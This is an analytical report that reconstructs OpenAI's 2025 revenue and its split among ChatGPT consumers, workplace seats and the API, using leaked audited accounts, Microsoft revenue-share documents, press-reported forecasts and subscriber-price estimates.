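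Coding tools are another plausible cause, since programming agents read and write a lot of text. The Information credited Codex, business sales and advertising tests with helping to drive OpenAI's revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Codex Helps Drive Nearly $6 Billion Quarter*. This is good evidence that Codex contributed to OpenAI's total revenue, but weaker evidence that it contributed to API revenue, because many people use Codex through a ChatGPT plan.

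### Whether the figure includes Codex

Altman didn't define "our API business", but it most likely excludes Codex use unless developers pay for it by the token. OpenAI's March announcement lists Codex's 2 million weekly users separately from the tokens its APIs process.

In *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, a newsletter from the research firm Sacra, Asplund (2026) estimated Codex's annualized revenue at $1 billion in January 2026. That estimate covers everything Codex brought in, while Altman's $1 billion was what the API added in one month. Codex's weekly users grew fivefold in the first three months of 2026, from about 400,000. Much of the revenue from that growth would have been counted in ChatGPT's total.

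### How much Azure sales add

It's also unclear whether Altman counted OpenAI's share of sales on Azure. The June 2025 definition of annualized revenue, which Sacra still uses, is ambiguous on this point.

Nearly all of the January increase must have come from customers who bought directly from OpenAI. OpenAI received only 20% of what Microsoft charged for OpenAI's models, so Azure customers would have had to spend $5 billion more a year to add $1 billion to OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft's sales of those models in all of 2025 were $1.5 billion, according to Nayar.

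OpenAI's accounts support the $1.5 billion figure. Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million in 2025, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which reported on the leaked audited accounts. At a 20% share, that implies $1.52 billion of Azure sales.

The two estimates may not be independent, because The Information based its analysis partly on OpenAI's private financial documents. Microsoft also shared about 20% of its Bing search revenue, according to KnowTechie's summary of TechCrunch reporting. If some of the $303 million came from Bing, Azure sales were lower than the calculation suggests.

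If Azure sales of OpenAI's models were $1.5 billion in 2025, customers spent about $3.5 billion on the models through OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI recorded about $2.3 billion of that as revenue, because net accounting left out about $1.2 billion of the Azure sales. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* includes the $303 million from Microsoft in OpenAI's $13.07 billion of booked revenue. The $303 million is 2.3% of the total, down from the 5% of annualized revenue that The Information reported for OpenAI's cut of Azure sales in 2024.

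Asplund's estimate of the missing sales is much larger. He wrote that counting Azure sales in full would raise OpenAI's annualized revenue in February 2026 from $25 billion to about $35 billion, and that the affected part was 10% of revenue. These figures are consistent if he meant that OpenAI's share of Azure sales was 10% of its revenue. That share would be $2.5 billion out of $12.5 billion of Azure sales, and OpenAI wouldn't have recorded the other $10 billion. But in the 2025 accounts, the share was 2.3% of revenue. At that rate, it would have been about $0.6 billion, and counting Azure sales in full would have added only $2.3 billion.

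In spring 2026, a person familiar with the numbers gave an estimate of up to $8 billion, which also looks high. Reaching $8 billion would require Azure sales of $10 billion a year, almost seven times the 2025 total, though sales could have grown quickly in early 2026.

Azure's exclusivity may also have held back OpenAI's own API sales. In a leaked memo reported by Gizmodo, Dresser wrote that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". When the companies ended that exclusivity in April 2026, Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Azure sales contributed about $300 million to OpenAI's revenue in 2025, but since the change they no longer add to it.

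## The audited accounts for 2025

The $303 million from Microsoft appears in OpenAI's audited financial statements, which Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, described in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, in June 2026. The statements show booked revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, about three and a half times the $3.7 billion of 2024. OpenAI's 2025 costs were $34 billion, including $19.18 billion for research and development, $7.5 billion for delivering the services it sold and $5.73 billion for sales and marketing.

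According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO* (2026), Zitron shared the figures with a newspaper, which confirmed them with people familiar with the matter. OpenAI declined to comment. Because the numbers were leaked, Garfinkle was still inclined to reserve judgment in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (2026).

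Earlier reporting supports the revenue figures, though that caution is reasonable. Based on OpenAI's disclosures to shareholders, The Information reported in 2025 that revenue in the first half of the year was around $4.3 billion, about 16% more than in all of 2024. That implies $3.7 billion for 2024, the same as the audited figure Zitron published months later.

The published extracts don't divide revenue by product. Zitron listed one revenue figure for each year, and the Financial Times gave no breakdown either. Zitron promised more detailed reporting on the documents within a month, but seems not to have published any product figures. The full statements may contain some, since companies' accounts often include a note dividing revenue by type.

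OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and its prospectus could eventually settle the matter. In late October, *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) still discussed what OpenAI's numbers would "likely" show.

### Reconciling $13.07 billion with "over $20 billion"

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $6 billion at the end of 2024 and $21.4 billion at the end of 2025. If it grew by the same percentage every month, its average over the year was the total increase divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio between the end and the start:

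$15.4 billion ÷ ln(21.4 ÷ 6) = $15.4 billion ÷ 1.27 = $12.1 billion

With steady percentage growth, OpenAI would have booked about $12.1 billion over the year. That is less than $13.7 billion, the midpoint between $6 billion and $21.4 billion, because more of the increase comes late in the year.

The same method works for shorter periods and for 2024, when annualized revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion. The table compares the results with the revenue OpenAI recorded.

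| Period | Estimate from steady growth | Booked revenue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | $3.6 billion | $3.7 billion | $0.1 billion |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.8 billion | About $1.9 billion | $0.1 billion |
| First half of 2025 | $4.2 billion | About $4.3 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Second half of 2025 | $7.9 billion | About $8.8 billion | $0.9 billion |
| All of 2025 | $12.1 billion | $13.07 billion | $1.0 billion |

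The first-quarter figure is less certain than the others because it is based on The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, which reported that revenue in the first quarter of 2026 had tripled in a year. "Tripled" is approximate, so the true figure for the first quarter of 2025 could be a few hundred million dollars higher or lower. The second-half figure is the audited total minus the reported first half.

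The estimate is very close for 2024 and for the first half of 2025. This is good evidence that Friar's annualized totals and the accounts cover the same business, and that most of the gap between $13 billion and $20 billion comes from growth. The estimate leaves about $1 billion unexplained, nearly all of it from the second half of 2025.

### Payments from SoftBank and Microsoft

The missing $1 billion may be revenue that OpenAI's annualized figure leaves out, such as Microsoft licensing fees and large one-time deals. The accounts show 2025 payments to OpenAI from two of its investors, $867 million from the Japanese technology investor SoftBank and $303 million from Microsoft.

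Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the two payments together equal about 9% of the year's revenue. SoftBank's payment alone equals 6.6%. Adding SoftBank's $867 million to the $12.1 billion estimate gives just under $13.0 billion, and adding both payments gives about $13.3 billion. Both results are within 2% of the audited total.

This close match doesn't prove that the payments explain the gap. The published extracts don't show when in the year SoftBank paid, or whether OpenAI treated the money as a one-time deal. The $867 million appears in the extracts as a payment, but Cape Fear Advisors counted all of it as revenue. If SoftBank paid in advance for services it would use in 2026, OpenAI would have booked only part of the money as revenue in 2025.

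Little is known about what SoftBank bought. In February 2025 the two companies announced that SoftBank would spend $3 billion a year to use OpenAI's products across its companies. The $867 million may be the first spending under that agreement, though it is less than a third of the promised annual amount.

The product split depends on what SoftBank bought. If it was paying for ChatGPT Enterprise seats, the money belongs with ChatGPT, but if it was paying to build OpenAI's models into its own systems, at least some of the money belongs with the API. Any part that paid for custom development fits neither category well. Moving $867 million between ChatGPT and the API would shift the split by almost seven percentage points.

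Microsoft's payments come from Azure and Bing. The Azure share is effectively API revenue that reaches OpenAI through a reseller, while the Bing share is a licensing fee, separate from both ChatGPT and OpenAI's own API. Microsoft doesn't publish its revenue from either source, according to AI News' *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch article, so nobody outside the companies can divide the $303 million between the two sources.

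### Other explanations for the gap

Growth may also have been uneven. OpenAI needed an average annualized pace of about $17.5 billion to book $8.8 billion in the second half. Steady percentage growth from $11.3 billion at midyear to $21.4 billion in December would have produced an average of only $15.8 billion. For uneven growth to explain the whole gap, without any excluded revenue, the annualized figure would have had to jump to nearly $19 billion by the end of September and then grow much more slowly.

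OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft provide some evidence of a jump. They rose by 66% between the second and third quarters of 2025, according to documents described in Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, compared with the 37% rise that steady growth would have produced. But the payments are an unreliable guide to total revenue, for reasons explained below, and a large deal booked in the third quarter could also have raised them.

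The year-end figure of $21.4 billion might also be too low. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was generating $2 billion a month by the end of 2025, or $24 billion a year. Steady growth from $6 billion to $24 billion would give $13.0 billion of booked revenue and leave almost no gap. However, the $2 billion is probably $1.78 billion (a twelfth of $21.4 billion) rounded up, because OpenAI gave the same monthly figure in March 2026, when its annualized revenue had already passed $25 billion.

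OpenAI could also have understated its annualized revenue by multiplying four weeks of sales by 12 instead of 13, as one report suggested. Correcting for this would raise the estimate for 2025 to about $13.1 billion, close to the figure in the accounts. But if OpenAI used the same method in both years, the correction would also raise the estimate for 2024 to almost $4.0 billion, well above the $3.7 billion it booked.

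Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 is another reason to doubt this explanation. Even if annualized revenue stopped growing after it reached $25 billion in February, OpenAI should have booked about $5.9 billion that quarter, but it booked $5.7 billion. The annualized figure therefore slightly overstated revenue in early 2026, after understating it in late 2025. A consistent undercount would not produce that pattern, but a few large deals in late 2025 could.

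Finally, the starting point is uncertain. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI says its annualized revenue hits $10 billion* (2025) put annualized revenue at about $5.5 billion in December 2024, compared with Friar's $6 billion. Starting from $5.5 billion lowers the estimate for 2025 to $11.7 billion and widens the gap to about $1.4 billion. The two starting figures may differ because of rounding, or because Friar's includes some revenue that the June definition excluded.

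The SoftBank payment is the most likely explanation for most of the gap, because it is about the right size and is the kind of deal OpenAI said it excluded. A burst of growth in the third quarter may also explain some of it.

### The consumer-business split over the full year

The same averaging method can turn Friar's 70/30 and 60/40 splits into an estimate for the whole of 2025.

Annualized consumer revenue rose from $4.2 billion to $12.8 billion, averaging about $7.7 billion if it grew at a steady rate. Business revenue rose from $1.8 billion to $8.6 billion, averaging about $4.3 billion on the same assumption. The full-year split would then be about 64% consumer and 36% business. The business share was higher at year-end, at 40%, because business revenue grew faster.

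This is an estimate, and OpenAI has not published a figure to compare it with. It assumes that Friar's percentages are accurate, that they apply to the ends of the two years and that each group's revenue grew by a constant percentage. If both of her rounded splits were off by up to two and a half percentage points in the same direction, the consumer share for the year would be between 62% and 67%.

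The estimate also assumes that the missing $1 billion splits between consumers and businesses in the same proportion as the rest. This assumption affects the estimate more than the rounding does, as the next table shows.

| Source of the missing $1 billion | Consumer revenue in 2025 | Business revenue in 2025 | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups, in proportion | $8.4 billion | $4.7 billion | 64/36 |
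| Business customers only | $7.7 billion | $5.3 billion | 59/41 |
| Consumers only | $8.7 billion | $4.3 billion | 67/33 |

If consumer and business sales followed Friar's percentages, the consumer/business split of the year's booked revenue was closer to 64/36 than 60/40. But if SoftBank's payment accounts for the gap, most of the missing money came from a business customer, and the split for all booked revenue moves back to about 60/40. The match with Friar's year-end figure would be a coincidence, because her percentages would not have included the SoftBank money.

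In all three cases, consumers supplied between $7.7 billion and $8.7 billion of the $13.07 billion. The business revenue estimate is less certain in relative terms, because its highest value is almost a quarter above its lowest.

### The Microsoft revenue-share leak

Seven months before he obtained the accounts, Zitron published other leaked documents that seemed to show much lower revenue. They listed what Microsoft received under its agreement to take 20% of OpenAI's revenue. Dividing each payment by 20% should give the revenue it was based on, and Zitron presented the results as minimums.

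| Period | Payments to Microsoft | Implied minimum revenue | Audited or reported revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | $493.8 million | $2.47 billion | $3.7 billion |
| First half of 2025 | $454.7 million | $2.27 billion | About $4.3 billion |
| January to September 2025 | $865.9 million | $4.33 billion | Not published |

If the implied figures were OpenAI's whole revenue, every estimate of what its products earned in early 2025 would have to be cut by almost half. Zitron wrote that he could not reconcile the implied figures with earlier reporting or see how OpenAI would reach $13 billion for the year. According to Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, he still called that total very unlikely in April 2026, because it would have required about $8 billion in revenue in one quarter.

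The audited accounts show that the implied figures were far too low. In 2024, the year that can be compared directly, the revenue implied by the payments was only two-thirds of the audited figure. For 2025, revenue of $4.33 billion through September would have left $8.7 billion for the last three months. OpenAI booked only $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when it was larger, so it must have earned much more than $4.33 billion by September. Pixel Envy, a blog often critical of Zitron's work on AI, credited him with the scoop but pointed out that it undermined his earlier claims.

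TechCrunch offered a partial explanation soon after the leak. Its source said the payments were net, meaning that Microsoft had already subtracted what it owed OpenAI for Bing and Azure, according to The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*. For example, if OpenAI owed Microsoft $100 million and Microsoft owed OpenAI $30 million, the documents would show a payment of $70 million. Dividing that by 20% would give revenue of $350 million instead of the true $500 million.

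Netting the two companies' payments against each other could explain most of the difference for 2024. A full 20% of OpenAI's revenue would have been $740 million, about $246 million more than Microsoft received. If OpenAI's cut of Azure sales equaled 5% of OpenAI's revenue that year, as The Information's reporting suggested, it was about $185 million, and payments from Bing could have made up much of the rest.

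Netting the two companies' payments against each other doesn't fully explain the gap for 2025. A 20% share of OpenAI's $4.3 billion first-half revenue would be $860 million, about $405 million more than Microsoft received. The accounts show that Microsoft paid OpenAI only $303 million in the whole year. Even if half of that fell in the first six months, adding it back would raise the revenue implied by Microsoft's receipts from $2.27 billion to only about $3.0 billion.

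Some other adjustment must have reduced the payments. OpenAI may not have owed Microsoft a share of all its revenue, or the companies may have settled part of what they owed each other outside the $303 million. Delayed payment is less likely, because Zitron wrote that the documents list each amount under the quarter when OpenAI incurred it. Without the terms of the agreement, the leaked payments can't be used to calculate OpenAI's total revenue or to divide it by product.

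Zitron had made a better estimate from other outlets' reporting only days before he published the leak. *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew* put revenue at around $8 billion by the end of September 2025. That would leave about $5.1 billion for the fourth quarter, which fits annualized revenue of $21.4 billion at the end of the year. He offered the estimate as a reason to doubt Altman's recent statement that 2025 revenue would be "well more" than $13 billion. Zitron had some reason for doubt, since the audited total passed $13 billion by only about half a percent.

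## Internal revenue forecasts reported by the press

The published extracts from OpenAI's accounts give only total revenue, but forecasts that the company prepared for investors divide its 2025 revenue by product. The Information reported most of these forecasts, and other outlets summarized its articles. The forecasts attribute about $2 billion of a total near $13 billion to the API. Forecast revenue from ChatGPT rose from about $8 billion in the spring to almost $10 billion in September.

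### The forecasts in date order

In autumn 2024 OpenAI expected ChatGPT to remain its largest source of revenue in the following years. It also thought new products such as video generation and robotics software might overtake the API by late 2025, with nearly $2 billion in revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*.

By March 2025 OpenAI had said it expected $12.7 billion in revenue for the year, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. The Information published a breakdown by product on April 23, using information OpenAI had shared with current and potential investors, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expects New Products to Drive Revenue to $125 Billion in 2029*. The Information reported a revised forecast on September 5 without citing a source, as Reuters' *OpenAI expects business to burn $115 billion through 2029, The Information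 reports* (2025) noted.

The April figures in the table come from The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion*, and the September figures from The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. The November figure comes from Chang's *Anthropic reportedly poised to reach US$70 billion in revenue by 2028*. The last column compares each total with the $13.07 billion OpenAI booked.

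| Reported | ChatGPT | API | Agents | Total | Booked revenue against forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | No figure | No figure | No figure | $12.7 billion | $0.4 billion higher |
| April 2025 | About $8 billion (62%) | About $2 billion (15%) | About $3 billion (23%) | About $13 billion | Probably $0.4 billion higher |
| September 2025 | Almost $10 billion (77%) | About $2 billion (15%) | About $1 billion (8%) | About $13 billion | About $0.1 billion higher |
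| November 2025 | No figure | $1.8 billion | No figure | No figure | No total to compare |

The April total is probably the same $12.7 billion rounded up, because the September forecast was about $300 million above the earlier one. That would make the September total $13.0 billion. This is consistent with a February 2026 report by The Information that OpenAI had beaten its own forecast by $100 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

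The Deep Dive's *Leaked* (2026) put OpenAI's internal revenue target for 2025 at only $10 billion, which matches none of these totals. That is close to the September forecast for ChatGPT alone, so the outlet may have mistaken ChatGPT's revenue for the whole company's.

### Why the ChatGPT forecast rose and the agents forecast fell

Between April and September, the forecast total hardly changed, but about $2 billion of it shifted from agents to ChatGPT. Agents are programs, such as OpenAI's Operator, that carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI was reportedly planning to charge $2,000 to $20,000 a month for some of them.

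Part of the change was growth. The Information wrote in September that ChatGPT's revenue was growing faster than OpenAI had projected half a year earlier. But OpenAI was also planning to build Operator more deeply into ChatGPT. If it then counted some agent revenue as ChatGPT revenue, part of the $2 billion was reclassified revenue, though the reported figures don't show how much.

SoftBank's planned spending may explain OpenAI's forecast for agent revenue better than Operator does. The April forecast of $3 billion matches what SoftBank planned to spend each year on OpenAI's agent products, according to The Decoder, so OpenAI may have expected nearly all of its agent revenue to come from SoftBank. SoftBank paid $867 million in 2025, close to the revised forecast of about $1 billion.

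No report identifies the customers OpenAI meant, so this is an inference from two matching numbers. If it is right, OpenAI's documents list the SoftBank money in a third category, separate from ChatGPT and the API.

### How far to trust the forecasts

These documents have a big advantage over outside estimates because they use OpenAI's own product categories and sales data. Their forecasts of total revenue for 2025 were also accurate. The September forecast was still hard to get right, even though two-thirds of the year had passed. OpenAI had booked only $4.3 billion in the first half and was aiming for $13 billion for the year, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI revenue hits $4.3 billion in first half of 2025, report says* (2025). It needed $8.7 billion in the second half and booked about $8.8 billion.

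The long-range forecasts are much less reliable. OpenAI's projection of its 2030 revenue rose from $174 billion in April 2025 to about $200 billion that September and $284 billion in 2026. The Information asked how anyone could take forecasts that far out seriously, and quoted the investor Jim Chanos, who suggested they were maybe "just guesses". OpenAI made these projections while it was raising money, so it had a reason to make the later years look large. It had less room to exaggerate the current year, because investors would soon see the result.

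That check works for total revenue but not for revenue by product. OpenAI apparently reached $13 billion with far more revenue from ChatGPT and far less from agents than it had planned, so an accurate total is weak evidence that the API figure was accurate.

The published product figures are also rough. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's ballooning costs, falling API forecasts could ripple through AI partner stacks* reported that the September revision cut the API forecast by $5 billion over five years and the agents forecast by $26 billion. The Decoder's two tables imply cuts of about $16 billion for the API and $14 billion for agents from 2025 to 2029. The totals are close, at $31 billion and $30 billion, but the split between the API and agents is very different. The error for 2025 alone should be much smaller because the amounts are smaller, but "about $2 billion" could easily be off by a few hundred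 million dollars.

Nearly all the outlets were summarizing The Information, so their agreement adds little evidence that the figures are right. The Information's reporters may have seen only parts of the documents, and the summaries don't define the revenue categories, so readers can't tell, for example, whether API revenue includes OpenAI's share of Azure sales.

### The $1.8 billion API forecast

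In November 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic expected its API revenue for the year to be roughly double OpenAI's. Chang, citing TechCrunch's summary of that report, put the figures at $3.8 billion for Anthropic and $1.8 billion for OpenAI.

The $1.8 billion may be Anthropic's estimate for OpenAI rather than OpenAI's own forecast, as many readers assumed, because The Information's source for the article was a person with knowledge of Anthropic's finances. The distinction makes little practical difference, since OpenAI's own forecasts of "about $2 billion" in April and September would both be consistent with $1.8 billion.

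If the API brought in $1.8 billion, it supplied about 14% of the $13.07 billion. Each additional $100 million in API revenue would raise that share by about 0.8 percentage points.

The outcome was probably somewhat higher, at about 15%. OpenAI's direct API sales reached nearly $2 billion, according to the later report by The Information that Nayar summarized. One likely reason is strong demand. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had to buy more expensive computing capacity at short notice in 2025 because customers used ChatGPT and the API more than it had expected. The GPT-5.2 price increase can't have contributed much, since it took effect less than three weeks before the end of the year.

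The API's share of revenue also depends on what counts as API revenue. Adding the $303 million from Microsoft would bring the share to almost 18%. Adding SoftBank's $867 million as well would bring it to about 24%, if that money was also API spending and isn't already included in the $2 billion. That is unlikely, because OpenAI's forecasts have a separate line for agents.

Anthropic's total revenue in 2025 was close to its forecast. It expected about $4.7 billion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, and its stock market filing shows $4.6 billion, as Forlini reported. So its API revenue was probably close to $3.8 billion.

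But the two-to-one ratio exaggerates how much more customers spent on Anthropic's models, because Anthropic counts cloud partners' sales gross and OpenAI counts them net. If OpenAI counted sales of its models through Azure in full, its figure would be roughly $3.5 billion, only slightly behind Anthropic's.

### A figure for workplace seats

The documents that The Information described in February 2026 used different categories, listing consumer revenue, "ChatGPT Enterprise and B2B" (business-to-business) revenue and API revenue separately. ChatGPT Enterprise and B2B revenue was $2 billion in 2025. Unlike the earlier numbers, this one covers a completed year. It is the closest thing to an official figure for what organizations paid for ChatGPT, but The Decoder's summary doesn't define "B2B", and the figure could include SoftBank's payment.

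Subtracting $2 billion for Enterprise and B2B and $1.8 billion for the API from $13.07 billion leaves about $9.3 billion, or 71%, in consumer revenue. Using the higher API figure of $2.3 billion, which includes Microsoft's payments, leaves about $8.8 billion, or 67%. Both results exceed the $7.7 billion to $8.7 billion implied by Friar's year-end percentages, the second only slightly. Rounding could explain the difference, because "$2 billion" might mean anything up to almost $2.5 billion.

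At a Goldman Sachs conference after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, an OpenAI executive described the company as "roughly split 70/30" between consumers and enterprise and expected revenue of about $13 billion for the year, according to Briefly's *Top OpenAI exec dishes at a Goldman Sachs conference*. Friar's figures would put the split at about 63/37 by September, assuming steady growth between them.

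The executive may have been repeating an old ratio. If the split had been exactly 70/30 at the end of September, annualized business revenue would have had to grow from about $4.7 billion to $8.6 billion in three months, while consumer revenue rose by less than a fifth. Still, someone is more likely to say 70% when the figure is 67% than when it is 63%, so the remark slightly supports the higher estimates.

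### Where the 73/27 split comes from

Many articles say OpenAI gets 73% of its revenue from ChatGPT and 27% from the API. Sacra's *OpenAI's Early ChatGPT Monetization Strategy* gives this split for 2025. SaaStr's *Anthropic may never catch OpenAI but it's already 40% as big* attributes the split to the analyst Tanay Jaipuria and labels the 73% "consumer subscriptions".

The split almost certainly comes from a New York Times article by Mike Isaac and Erin Griffith, published on September 27, 2024 and quoted by Willison (2024). According to financial documents that the newspaper reviewed, OpenAI expected sales of about $3.7 billion in 2024, with $2.7 billion (73%) from ChatGPT and $1 billion (27%) from other businesses using its technology. The split can't be a result for 2025, because it was already circulating in early October 2024.

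The well-known percentages are a forecast for 2024, made before that year was over. Some early posts also credited them to FutureSearch, but its own estimate was quite different. *A breakdown of OpenAI's revenue* (dschwarz, 2024) put the API's annualized revenue at $510 million in June 2024, which was 15% of OpenAI's $3.4 billion total.

The 73/27 split divides revenue by product, so SaaStr's label is wrong. The phrase "other businesses using its technology" could include companies that bought ChatGPT seats, but they could have accounted for little of the $1 billion, because The Information had reported that the API alone reached that annual pace in March 2024. In the same article, it described ChatGPT subscriptions as the majority of revenue "by quite a margin".

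The labels probably became confused because the reported shares for consumer subscriptions and for ChatGPT as a whole are almost the same. In October 2024 Friar told Bloomberg that consumer subscriptions brought in roughly 75% of revenue, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI CFO says 75 per cent of its revenue comes from paying*. That figure splits revenue by customer. ChatGPT's share also includes workplace seats, so the two figures can't both be exact for the same period.

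Even for 2024, the split may not have matched actual revenue. The Decoder's April 2025 table shows about $3.5 billion from ChatGPT and $0.5 billion from the API in 2024, while its September table shows about $3 billion and $1 billion. The API's share could therefore have been anywhere from an eighth to a quarter. An eighth would fit Friar's statement better, since it would leave about 12% of revenue for workplace seats.

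No reported forecast for 2025 has an API share near 27%. A 27% share of the $13.07 billion that OpenAI booked would be $3.5 billion, almost twice the $1.8 billion forecast for the API.

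## Estimates from subscriber numbers and prices

Multiplying the number of people on each ChatGPT plan by its price gives an estimate that doesn't depend on Friar's percentages or OpenAI's revenue forecasts. For the end of 2025, list prices imply about $12 billion a year from consumers and $2 billion to $3 billion from workplace seats. Subtracting both from the annualized year-end total of $21.4 billion leaves about $6.4 billion to $7.4 billion for the API, which is more than it seems to have earned.

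### Consumer subscribers by plan

OpenAI has not published how many people subscribe to each plan. The best evidence comes from projections that The Information obtained in April 2026. At the start of that year, OpenAI expected Go subscribers to increase about 36-fold, to 112 million. It expected Plus subscribers to fall 80%, to about 9 million, as tens of millions moved to the cheaper Go plan. It expected Pro subscribers to double but stay under 1% of the total.

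The 2025 subscriber numbers can be worked out from these forecasts. Dividing 112 million by 36 gives about 3 million Go subscribers, and multiplying 9 million by five gives 45 million Plus subscribers. *OpenAI Projects ChatGPT Plus subscriptions to drop by 80%* (Zitron, 2026) gives 3 million and 44 million. The lower Plus number fits slightly better with another detail of the projections, reported in *OpenAI forecasts $8 ChatGPT Go tier will drive consumer subscribers to 122M* (Shopifreaks, 2026), which is that Go made up 7% of paying subscribers in 2025. With 45 million on Plus, Go's share would round to 6%.

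OpenAI forecast 122 million consumer subscribers in total. Pro would have fewer than 1.2 million of them after doubling, so it must have started with at most 0.6 million. Subtracting Go and Plus from the total leaves about 1 million for Pro, which suggests it started with around half a million.

| Plan | Subscribers at the end of 2025 | List price per month | Annual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | 44 million | $20 | $10.6 billion |
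| Pro | About 0.5 million | $200 | $1.2 billion |
| Go | About 3 million | About $5 | $0.2 billion |
| Total | About 47.5 million | | About $12 billion |

The total is 56% of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of the year. Using 45 million Plus subscribers raises it to $12.2 billion, or 57%. Plus alone supplied about half of the company's revenue. Pro had only about 1% of the subscribers but brought in a tenth of consumer revenue, so a small error in its subscriber count matters. Every 100,000 Pro subscribers add $240 million a year to the estimate.

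Friar's 60/40 split implies $12.8 billion from consumers, about $0.8 billion more than the estimate from subscriber numbers. The two methods are independent and their results are close, but the estimate uses list prices, so it should be an upper limit on actual revenue. Rounding could explain the difference. With 45 million Plus and 0.6 million Pro subscribers, the estimate rises to $12.4 billion, or 58% of total revenue, which Friar could easily have rounded to 60%.

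### Checks on the consumer estimate

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had more than 50 million consumer subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), January and February were on track to be its best months ever for new subscribers. A count of 47.5 million at the end of 2025 is consistent with the February total, but it leaves fairly little room for record growth in those two months.

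The number of subscribers had been growing by about 2.3 million a month since July. If it grew at least that fast in January and February and ended barely above 50 million, OpenAI had only about 45 million subscribers at the end of December. That would lower the estimate by about $0.6 billion if the subscribers subtracted were all on Plus. But "more than 50 million" could mean 53 million, and net growth may not have been a record even if the number of new subscribers was, because other people were canceling.

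July is a harder test. About 35 million people were paying for Plus or Pro that month, roughly 5% of weekly users, according to a Reuters summary of The Information's reporting in Cyprus Mail (2025). The Information used the same number in a later article about ChatGPT Agent, whose four million users at its peak were about 11% of the 35 million. (The 20 million paying subscribers that Fortune (2025) still cited in October must be an older count.)

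If all 35 million subscribers had been on Plus, they would have been paying $8.4 billion a year. That is 70% of OpenAI's annualized revenue in mid-July, which was about $12 billion if it grew steadily. If 1% of subscribers were on Pro, the share would be 77%. Based on Friar's figures, the consumer share was about 65% by then. The method therefore overestimates the consumer share in July and slightly underestimates it in December, and the close match at year-end is partly luck. An error of 10% or more in either direction is quite possible.

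The July result also suggests that the average subscriber pays less than list price. Where the advertised price includes sales tax, as it did for Go in India, OpenAI keeps only part of that price. If the average Plus subscriber brought in $18 a month instead of $20, the year-end estimate would fall to about $11 billion, or 51% of annualized revenue, which would be hard to reconcile with a 60/40 split.

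Free and local offers affect the estimate much less. Even if every Go subscriber had been on OpenAI's free year in India, the estimate would fall by only $0.2 billion.

Later totals show that OpenAI counted its subscribers more accurately than it predicted their behavior. In November 2026 Friar said that OpenAI had more than 100 million subscribers, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, a Chinese report citing the Wall Street Journal. She also said that revenue was evenly divided between consumers and businesses, which puts the consumer half at about $25 billion a year. Advertising supplied about $1 billion of that, based on the August figure in Sacra's *OpenAI*. The remaining $24 billion is about $240 per subscriber, which matches the annual price of Plus.

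If subscribers had moved to Go as projected, the average would have been only about $90 to $125. Apparently, either most Plus subscribers kept their plan or enough people bought Pro to make up for those who left Plus. The forecast did poorly, but that doesn't cast doubt on the 2025 numbers, because OpenAI could take those from its own billing records.

### Workplace seats

OpenAI has published more about its business customers, counting them as "paying business users" in some announcements and "ChatGPT for Work seats" in others. The two counts appear to belong to one series. OpenAI's *1 million business customers* (2025) described 7 million seats as a 40% increase in two months, which matches growth from 5 million paying business users.

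| Date | Paying business users or seats |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2 million |
| June 2025 | 3 million |
| August 2025 | 5 million |
| November 5, 2025 | More than 7 million |
| December 2025 | More than 7 million |
| February 2026 | More than 9 million |

The first two counts come from Paoli, the August one from Drecksler and the December one from OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). If the number of seats grew steadily between November and February, it would have been about 8 million at the end of the year. At $25 to $30 per seat a month, 8 million seats would bring in $2.4 billion to $2.9 billion a year, and 7 million seats at $25 would bring in $2.1 billion.

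Few customers outside the self-service Business plan pay those prices, and universities pay far less. OpenAI has sold "well over a million" licenses to colleges worldwide, a spokesperson told Bloomberg, according to PYMNTS. The University of Southern California's negotiations started at $1.5 million a year for 5,500 subscriptions, about $23 a month each, and ended at $2.50 a month for 80,000 users, according to Daily Trojan's *USC’s ChatGPT Edu subscription costs $3.1 million per year, provost says*. A million licenses at around $3 a month would bring in about $36 million a year, compared with $300 million at $25. Nonprofits also get discounts, including half off Enterprise, according to The Decoder.

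Enterprise customers pay more, but sources disagree on how much. Redress Compliance, a consultancy that negotiates software contracts for buyers, puts the list price at $60 a month and says its clients got 15 to 40% off in 2024 and 2025, which means they paid $36 to $51.

Other evidence suggests a lower price. OpenAI quoted a private equity firm about $800,000 a year for 3,000 Enterprise seats, according to a repost of The Information's reporting on the investing site Longport. That is about $22 per seat per month, less than the Business plan. However, this was a single quote, meant to win a customer away from Microsoft, and it included a 20% discount. Without the discount, the price would have been about $28, less than half of $60.

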